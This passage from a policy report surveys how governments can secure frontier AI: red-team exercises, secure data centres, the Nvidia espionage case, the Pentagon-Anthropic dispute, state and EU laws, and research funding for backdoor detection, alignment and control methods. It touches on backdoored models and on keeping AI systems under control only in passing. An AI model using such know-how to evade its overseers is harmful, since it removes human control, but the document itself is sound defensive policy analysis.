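| Software | Audit AI companies' code, replace insecure components, develop mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended | NSA, CISA, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
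| Hardware | Share anti-tamper technology, fund secure hardware, map supply chains and perhaps stockpile critical parts | DARPA, National Science Foundation, Commerce Department |
| Personnel | Develop staff screening, advise on access controls, set up a way for staff to report threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small prototypes, then build at full scale | Defense Department, Energy Department |
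| Security operations | Attack important AI systems every three months, share intelligence about states' plans | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

In the quarterly exercises, government teams would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. They would also start some attacks with an employee's login details to see how much damage an insider could do. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly, so the exercises go beyond voluntary help.

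The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but Nevo gives no total for the whole sprint. The government would own the data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The timetable for building them looks optimistic, since full-scale construction would start only after a feasibility study and successful prototypes.

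Nevo argues for the sprint because it would keep options open. The government would develop the tools now, and it or the companies could adopt them later if AI became important enough to national security. Developing the tools would not slow AI research, although using them might. Preparing early therefore costs little for software and staff screening, but most of the cost of a data centre comes before anyone can use it.

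The prototypes would run finished models but not train new ones. Nevo suggests using them as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to be critical. By then, a spy might already have copied the weights from the less secure data centre where the company trained the model, so the shelter would mainly protect against later theft and sabotage.

### The Nvidia case

Counterintelligence help became a public issue on 29 October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that an executive at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was passing information to officials in Beijing. The executive had developed a "close relationship" with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The newspaper also reported that officials had briefed Trump, who took no action.

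Nvidia responded that Huang's contacts with the executive were not unusual and that meeting customers was part of the job, according to ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). The company said it was "confident" that government officials would tell it about anyone they considered a threat to American industry. China's foreign ministry called the reports baseless. Neither Megaspeed nor the executive responded to ABC News.

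In November, according to an Nvidia press release, the board's independent members hired a former acting US attorney and his law firm to investigate. The board said it had no reason to believe the company had lost any secrets. Huang resigned, but the board unanimously reinstated him less than two weeks later, after the US government assured it that his return would not pose a national security risk. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Trump intervened personally to bring Huang back, and that congressional committees still planned to question Nvidia executives.

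CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) warns against reading too much into the affair. Evidence that a foreign service tried to get close to someone is not evidence that it obtained any technology, or that export controls failed. The case therefore cannot show that counterintelligence failed to prevent a theft, but it does raise the narrower question of when officials should warn a company about someone they suspect.

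Nvidia's statement does not make clear whether officials had warned the company about the Megaspeed executive. An early warning lets a targeted company break off contact before it gives away anything useful. But it can also alert the suspect or reveal how the agency found out. Investigators who want to keep watching a suspect therefore have a reason not to warn the company, which leaves it at risk.

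When the possible target is the chief executive, the company's security staff are in an awkward position because they work for that person. An outside agency could warn the board instead, but the government may not be neutral either. ABC News notes that Trump is a close ally of Huang's and owns Nvidia shares. Outsiders also cannot see the evidence behind the government's assurance.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives complain that this help is often one-sided. Agencies often cannot tell a company what became of its report without exposing an investigation. But a company that never hears back has less reason to report the next suspicious contact, so agencies could eventually receive less information too.

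### Objections to relying on the government

The NSA spies on foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws can help with both. A company that gives the agency early access for testing might also be giving it a new hacking tool. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warns that when intelligence agencies use AI in secret, the public may never learn of illegal acts or mistakes. The order's conditions on use could restrict officials to testing, and a civilian body such as CAISI could do more of the work. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether either safeguard is in place.

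Secrecy also makes the rules less predictable. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without notice, because the threshold is classified. Hiding the benchmark's questions makes sense because it stops developers from training their models to score well or badly on them, but this is no reason to hide the number of models tested or the rules on what officials may do with those models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

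The government may not be good enough at security to help. US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches themselves, so a model might be no safer with them. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, responds to doubts about government competence in general by arguing that a government lacking the capacities it needs for national security should build them. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but until those capacities exist, it would be prudent for companies to give agencies no more access than a test requires.

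Large companies can use government help more easily than small ones. They can afford cleared staff, secure rooms and lawyers to negotiate the terms of access, and the government already knows them. Early access to covered models may give the trusted partners a further advantage over competitors. This imbalance matters less for testing frontier models, because few small companies can train one. For other kinds of help, unclassified guidance and shared software tools would spread the benefits more widely than secret briefings.

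Voluntary schemes also work only if companies join. If a developer is three months ahead of its closest rival, a 30-day wait uses up a third of its lead, and the rival may decide not to wait. The prospect of government contracts may persuade some companies to join, but it gives little incentive to those that do not want such contracts. OpenAI, which would be subject to any new rules, has called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

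## Can governments require companies to be secure?

Voluntary help reaches only the companies that accept it. To bind the others, a government can write security terms into its contracts, make companies publish a security plan and follow it, or keep products off the market unless their makers meet a standard. It can also require developers to get a license, or make them pay for the harm a theft causes. The consequences of refusing range from losing a single customer to losing the right to operate.

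### Security terms in defence contracts

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The standards must cover insider threats, staff training, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. They must also cover monitoring, incident reporting and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data. Contractors with the most capable systems must give them protection similar to that of the networks US agencies use for intelligence and military command.

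The standards bind any company that contracts with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system, including cloud providers. They protect the model's weights, source code and training data, as well as algorithmic insights ("details of any methods and algorithms"). However, they apply only to systems the Pentagon has acquired, so they don't cover a developer's unreleased model, except perhaps for code and methods it shares with a model the Pentagon has bought.

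Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the Pentagon must amend its procurement rules or take similar action, which will make the standards requirements in all relevant contracts. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first.

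The Pentagon had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but it has no deadline for the standards, and there is no public sign that they are finished. The law directs the Pentagon to build on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. That scheme began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and took years to finalise, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*.

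A company that accepts such terms and ignores them risks legal action. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with contractors that had agreed to cybersecurity requirements but had not met them. But a company can also decline the contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and no developer would adopt a security measure costing $1 billion a year just to keep a customer of that size.

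### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used a procurement security power against Anthropic in a dispute unrelated to theft. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts.

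Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

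On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

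The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product's abilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an official memorandum noted that Anthropic can change Claude's weights and guardrails, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that controls lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Anthropic replies that it has no back door or kill switch. Its lawyer also argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

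Two courts have reached opposite results because the Pentagon made two designations under different statutes. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under section 3252 of the military code. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court also noted that Hegseth had treated Anthropic as essential to national security by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, days before he called the company a danger. It added that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

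On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement security law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that the definition covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. It also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

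The second designation therefore stands, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it.

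On the majority's reading, a company can have excellent defences against theft and still count as a security risk because it refuses a contract term. A developer may hesitate to open its systems to Pentagon inspectors if what they learn could be used in the next disagreement. The standards under section 1513 would be easier to trust if they listed the grounds for excluding a company, limited those grounds to theft and tampering, and let the company respond before it was excluded.

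### Publishing a security plan and following it

Three US states require large AI developers to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and to comply with it. California's law was the first (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the framework requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

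| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Security of weights | Framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Much the same | Same as California |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
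| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws sets a minimum level of security. A company that published a plan for SL2 and carried it out would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could be fined. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, although customers and journalists can compare what they publish. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets and security.

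The reporting duty has a large gap. In California and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copied a model and studied it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground, and officials might learn of it only after somebody had used the model to hurt people.

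Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can read the unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a clean report would not mean the defences could stop any particular attacker.

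The fines are too small to change much by themselves. A $1 million penalty is a thousandth of the yearly cost of the hypothetical $1 billion security measure described earlier. New York and Illinois also expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California lets employees who deal with safety risks sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting problems. This protection may matter more than the fines, because employees are the most likely to know that a published plan is untrue.

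It is too early to measure the effect of these laws. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The closest evidence comes from older laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has been stolen. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and found that identity theft caused by breaches fell by about 6%. The effect is modest, and those laws require companies to disclose the theft itself.

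### Security as a condition of selling in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, any developer that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

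The Act does not define "adequate". The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains what it means. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

A company that signs the code must set a security goal naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, so the minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The company must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. A developer of frontier models could hardly leave out foreign intelligence services, but the code doesn't specify how strong a state operation the defences must withstand.

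The code also lists security measures, including a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, background checks on staff and tests by outside experts. A company may replace these with others that achieve the same result. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. This requirement should cover many thefts that the American state laws miss.

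A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already public. Since open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, a developer's duty to protect a model may not last long. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model for free, but it makes less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in an older model can still harm everyone who uses it.

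The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these duties. From August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to demand information, order changes, withdraw a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. If the company were certain to be fined that much, the $1 billion measure would be justified, but at a one-in-ten chance the expected fine is only $120 million. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger incentive.

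### Licences and liability

A licensing authority can refuse permission until a company's defences are good enough. It acts before a theft, which matters because nobody can recall a stolen model. But a slow authority would delay every release, and a government could withhold the licence to win an unrelated dispute, much as the Pentagon used its designation.

The United States has no such licence for frontier AI, and the voluntary framework of June 2026 does not create one. Illinois comes closest. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to build or operate a frontier model there. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement identifies the developer, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is closer to a company register than a security test.

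Liability lets the company choose its defences and makes it pay if they fail. In the earlier example, a developer that had to cover the outsiders' $40 billion loss as well as its own $10 billion would buy the $1 billion measure that cuts the annual chance of theft by 3 percentage points.

Victims would rarely recover everything, though. If they recovered a share *q* of their losses, the measure would be worth 0.03 × ($10 billion + *q* × $40 billion) to the developer, which exceeds its cost only if *q* is above about 58%. Recovering that much would be hard when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Victims would have to discover the theft, connect it to the harm and show that the developer had been careless, and the developer might go bankrupt before it paid.

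### Do mandatory standards make companies safer?

The best argument for a common standard is that developers are racing each other, and a rule that binds them all means none falls behind by being careful. The standard also has to improve security in practice, and there is some evidence on that from other industries.

Defence contractors show that companies can claim to follow a security rule without being secure. From the end of 2017, contractors that handled sensitive information had to implement 110 security controls, and they largely assessed themselves. The Pentagon's inspector general visited a small group of them and reported in 2019 that they did not consistently apply even basic measures, such as multifactor login and strong passwords. One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the true figure at −142, and the company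 paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement with the Justice Department. CMMC adds outside assessments for many contractors, but it only began to appear in contracts in November 2025, so it is too early to tell whether it reduces theft.

Nuclear power plants are subject to a better kind of rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, then stages mock attacks to test them. In the 1990s, these exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, even though the operators had months of notice. Inspecting the plants' written plans had not been enough to find these weaknesses. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to withstand ten professional hackers for several months, which is roughly the attack that SL3 is meant to stop.

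Testing against an attacker also reduces the risk that the law will require outdated practices. For years, many security rules required people to change their passwords regularly. The US standards institute NIST advised against this in 2017, because people respond by choosing weaker passwords, but the payment card industry's standard kept requiring a change every 90 days. Detailed rules for AI data centres would become outdated sooner, because the technology changes much faster. A legislature can set the goal and leave the methods to an agency that can revise them, as section 1513 does.

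Security requirements do burden small companies, since many compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. The Pentagon estimated that an outside CMMC assessment and the related paperwork would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The state AI laws avoid this problem by applying their framework duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model while earning far less than that, and the model's weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

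Basic security requirements seem to help. Britain requires suppliers for some government contracts to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers simple defences such as software updates and access controls. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks. Some of that difference must arise because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. The scheme targets common attacks, the kind that SL1 and SL2 are meant to stop, and there is no comparable evidence for rules meant to stop attacks by the best state agencies.

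American nuclear plant operators don't have to defend against attacks by an enemy state, which are the government's responsibility. Responsibility for AI security could be divided in a similar way, with developers legally required to reach SL3 and the government providing protection above that level. But soldiers can defend a power plant from outside the fence, whereas a government would need access to a developer's own networks to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model.

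## How can governments pay for research that companies neglect?

A law can only require defences that exist. Nobody has a reliable way to find a backdoor in a trained model, and leading AI chips are very vulnerable to physical tampering. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes spending public money on research into both problems. Like the tampering detector in the earlier example, this research may not be profitable for any single company.

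### What companies pay for themselves

Companies readily fund research on failures that lose them customers, such as chatbots that give bad service or driverless cars that crash. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) expects them to neglect work whose benefits come late or go mostly to others. Research on how models acquire unexpected abilities is expensive and earns little in the short term. Protection against state attackers takes years to develop, and companies may not start without a clear sign that somebody will buy it. It is unclear who would be liable when AI agents from several developers interact and cause harm, so nobody has much reason to prevent such harm.

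Companies do some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, because models that follow instructions sell better. But methods for overseeing systems far more capable than today's earn nothing until such systems exist. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, can help a company fix its product, but IFP argues that companies put more effort into finding commercial uses for their models than into understanding them. A company that pays for a harder evaluation of its model may end up with a worse result to publish.

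Companies fund some defensive work that benefits everyone. Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million to improve the security of open-source software, according to the Linux Foundation. The backers all use such software, so each benefits directly, and sharing the cost makes the work affordable. If a government paid for the same work, its money might only replace theirs.

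### Push and pull

Push funding pays for research effort in advance, while pull funding pays for a result once somebody achieves it.

| Instrument | Type | What the government pays for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Push | A researcher's time and costs, on the strength of a proposal | The money is gone if the project fails |
| Public institute | Push | Permanent staff and equipment | It has to compete with companies for staff |
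| Free computing | Push | Time on large computers, or credits for using commercial models | It is little use to a group that cannot pay its researchers |
| Prize | Pull | The best entry, or any entry that meets a published target | Teams must find the money to compete |
| Advance purchase commitment | Pull | A set number of units of a product that does not exist yet | The government must describe the product in advance and keep its word |

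Suppose a government offers a $4 million prize for a security tool, and five equally good teams compete. Each has a 20% chance of winning, so entering is worth 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million to each. A risk-neutral team, meaning one that cares only about its average winnings, will spend up to that amount, so the prize can draw up to $4 million of spending from the five teams combined. With $4 million in grants, the government would have to choose the recipients in advance, and it would lose the money if they all failed.

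This calculation assumes that one of the teams will succeed. If there is a 50% chance that nobody meets the target, each team's chance of winning falls to 10% and its spending limit falls to $0.4 million. Together, the teams will spend at most $2 million, which is also what the government will pay on average. A prize moves the risk of failure from the taxpayer to the teams, but it doesn't make research cheaper on average.

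Teams will usually spend less than the $0.8 million limit, where they would only break even. If each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, each does best by spending $0.64 million, or $3.2 million in all. Beyond that, another dollar adds less than a dollar to a team's expected winnings. A university group that cannot afford to lose $0.64 million will spend less or stay out. The four losing teams may also have duplicated much of each other's work, although others can still learn from it if the rules require the losers to publish.

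An advance purchase commitment works similarly, but the government gets a product it can use. Suppose developing a tamper-resistant casing for AI servers costs $30 million, and the government promises to buy 10,000 casings for $4,000 more than each costs to make. A company that succeeds earns $40 million before development costs, so the project is worth trying if its chance of success is above 75%. The company also has to trust the government not to cancel the order or insist on a lower price once the $30 million has been spent.

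US agencies can already offer prizes under the America COMPETES Act of 2010. IFP recommends prizes where an agency can state a clear goal, and adds that a prize gives a problem prestige and attracts talented people to it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

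The prizes totaled $30.5 million (Woeste, *Hack to the Future*). The seven semifinal winners each received $2 million (DARPA, 2024), and the top three in the final won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The semifinal prizes worked partly as push funding because they gave the finalists money for another year of development.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, and its system ran on its own for about 143 hours.

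Teams earned 1 or 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, and 3 to 6 for a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the program. They could earn up to 7 for correctly linking findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 for linking them wrongly. The organisers set these weights by how much of a software developer's time an answer would save or waste. Late answers earned less, and a team that submitted many wrong ones lost part of its total. Without this penalty, the security company Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more, but only 32% of its repairs were valid.

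Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average cost per task was about $152, excluding the prize money, which came to about $484,000 per planted flaw. Neither figure measures value for money, because DARPA wanted tools that others could reuse.

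The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste reports that outside specialists reproduced 27. The affected projects do not treat some of these as security problems.

Zhang and colleagues show that reliability explains most of the difference in scores. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points and its system kept running throughout, while the second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because they failed on a program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs, triggered 34 of them, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant, correctly repaired 33. A team that had run such tools reliably could have finished in the top three, so the prize rewarded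 dependable engineering at least as much as new ideas.

Teams had to release their tools under an open-source licence to receive prize money or compete in the final, according to the security website Openwall (2024). However, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that most of the tools were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on a cloud set-up that no longer exists.

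DARPA and its partner added $1.4 million in prizes for building the tools into real software, and Chin and colleagues created a common framework for running the tools. Woeste reports that one team's system has since found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and that maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used the framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects.

### When nobody can judge the result

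Even in this contest, it was hard to tell good repairs from bad ones. A repair can stop a crash and still be wrong, for example by ending a loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that researchers reviewed 630 AI-written repairs by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong although they had passed every automatic check. A prize that relied on those checks would have paid for bad work. Checking by hand is slow, and Zhang and colleagues spent about a week of one person's time on the 50 or so repairs from each tool they tested.

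A prize is better suited to software with a mathematical proof that it behaves as intended, because a computer can check the proof. Such proofs used to take enormous effort. IFP cites seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took five years to verify. IFP proposes a grand challenge to use AI to make verification practical for critical infrastructure. Judges would still have to check that the proof covers the right property, since a program can be proven to meet a specification that is itself wrong.

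Alignment research is especially hard to score. A judge can check whether a method finds a backdoor that the organisers planted, but not whether it will keep a much more capable future system under control. IFP nevertheless proposes interpretability prizes, with separate tiers for narrower tasks such as identifying the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. Prizes could work for tasks whose answers judges can check, but they would draw researchers away from important questions that are hard to score. Grants avoid this problem because reviewers judge the plan and the people, but the funder takes the risk that the plan leads nowhere.

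### Britain's grants for alignment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charitable funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

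The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then funded 60 projects after expert review. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. The fund can also offer free computing and advice from AISI's researchers.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including the effect of letting a system remember or making it forget. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

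AISI awarded the first grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results. The British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round, which AISI planned for the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Stopping and starting funding disrupts research, because university groups have to hire people for years at a time.

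AISI is an example of push funding. It employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, which few academics could negotiate for themselves. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The announcement does not divide the £500 million between these purposes, so the amount for research could be small.

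ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, funds a narrower programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. It aims to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system, such as one controlling part of an electricity grid, act only after checking a proof that the action is acceptably safe. The teams on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include specialists in formal verification and in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them.

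The gatekeeper's proof would apply to a mathematical model of the world. If the model of the grid left out a type of equipment failure, the system could cause a blackout without breaking any proven rule. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines and networks that engineers already understand well, and much less promising for an AI system that deals with people.

### An American plan without a budget

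The *2025 AI Action Plan* calls on DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to mislead a model) and methods of keeping AI systems under control. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would take part. Agencies would also develop better evaluation methods, build secure sites for testing AI under realistic conditions, and hold an event where academics look for weaknesses in AI systems. The plan would expand a pilot scheme that provides computing, models and data, partly from technology companies, to researchers without large computers.

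The plan sets no budget for this work, so funding depends on how much Congress gives each agency and how the agency divides it. An agency's total budget is a poor guide to what it will spend on this work. Congress gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, after the White House asked for $3.9 billion, but that money covers every field of science.

In proposals published a month before the plan, Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and reliability without new legislation. A fellowship for young researchers and a fund for small, fast grants would together cost about $40 million a year, or the fellowship could start as a pilot for $5–10 million. Nevo's SL5 sprint would need far more, with tens of billions of dollars for data centres.

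### Would it have happened anyway?

Public funding is useful only if it leads to research that would not otherwise have happened, a property economists call additionality. Suppose a government spends £10 million on ways to detect backdoors, and companies then cancel £4 million they would have spent on the same problem. The public money has crowded out theirs, and only £6 million of the research is additional. Funding also adds little research if there are only a few hundred qualified people and all of them are busy, because the money mostly raises their pay.

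The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that a lack of researchers is not the main problem, although some applicants may have relabelled existing work. The fund also attracted private money, but OpenAI might have spent its £5.6 million on alignment anyway, perhaps on its own staff. Funding researchers outside OpenAI still has some advantage, because their results are less likely to stay inside the company.

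To measure how much research its grants add, AISI could track the 41 applicants it shortlisted and then rejected. If most of them carried out their projects with other money, the grants probably changed little. It would work best to compare proposals that narrowly succeeded with those that narrowly failed, since they should be of similar quality.

Good results are hard to interpret without a comparison. Kraprayoon supports fast grants by citing an earlier NSF scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results. That figure supports fast grants only if ordinary grants do worse. The AI Cyber Challenge has the same problem, because language models improved greatly between the semifinal and the final, and some of the teams' progress must have come from that. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers enter their own simple systems in future contests to show how much the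 teams add.

The contest may also have sped up progress that was coming anyway. Within a year of the final, AI companies were using their own general-purpose models for similar work, as in Project Glasswing. But nobody could be sure of this in 2023, and the teams' methods for confirming flaws and testing repairs remain useful with stronger models.

Public budgets are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. IFP puts private spending worldwide in the trillions of dollars. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is less than 0.004% of $1 trillion. Governments can therefore make a difference mainly where companies spend little, and even a small programme can matter there.

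A grant of £450,000 is far too little to train a frontier model, so researchers need access to companies' models and often donated computing. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies provide both and get early access to the results. This would let academics work on current systems, but companies could refuse access for studies likely to embarrass them. A public funder could reduce this risk by choosing the projects itself and guaranteeing the researchers' right to publish.

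### Protective technology first

Most of these programmes rely on differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the idea in 2002, doesn't require anyone to stop a dangerous technology forever. For example, if attackers will get AI that finds software flaws in 2027, it helps a great deal for defenders to have tools that repair those flaws in 2026. IFP makes a related argument that public research money can still make a difference despite the size of private AI budgets, because governments have long influenced the direction of technology through investments such as those in clean energy.

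The AI Cyber Challenge awarded about three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for proving it exists. But a system has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the same open-source tool and skip the repair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the systems to produce attacks automatically, but argue that defenders gain more if they can find and fix flaws first. That depends on how quickly repairs reach users. Teams submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average, but maintainers still have to review them and users have to install them.

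Critics doubt that funders can tell protective research from dangerous research in advance. For example, the training method in the Alignment Project's Stanford project might make models more predictable, but the researchers will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the result to build more capable models, including developers that ignore the safety benefits. Even pure safety research can add risk, because companies can sell a more reliable model to more customers and put it to riskier uses.

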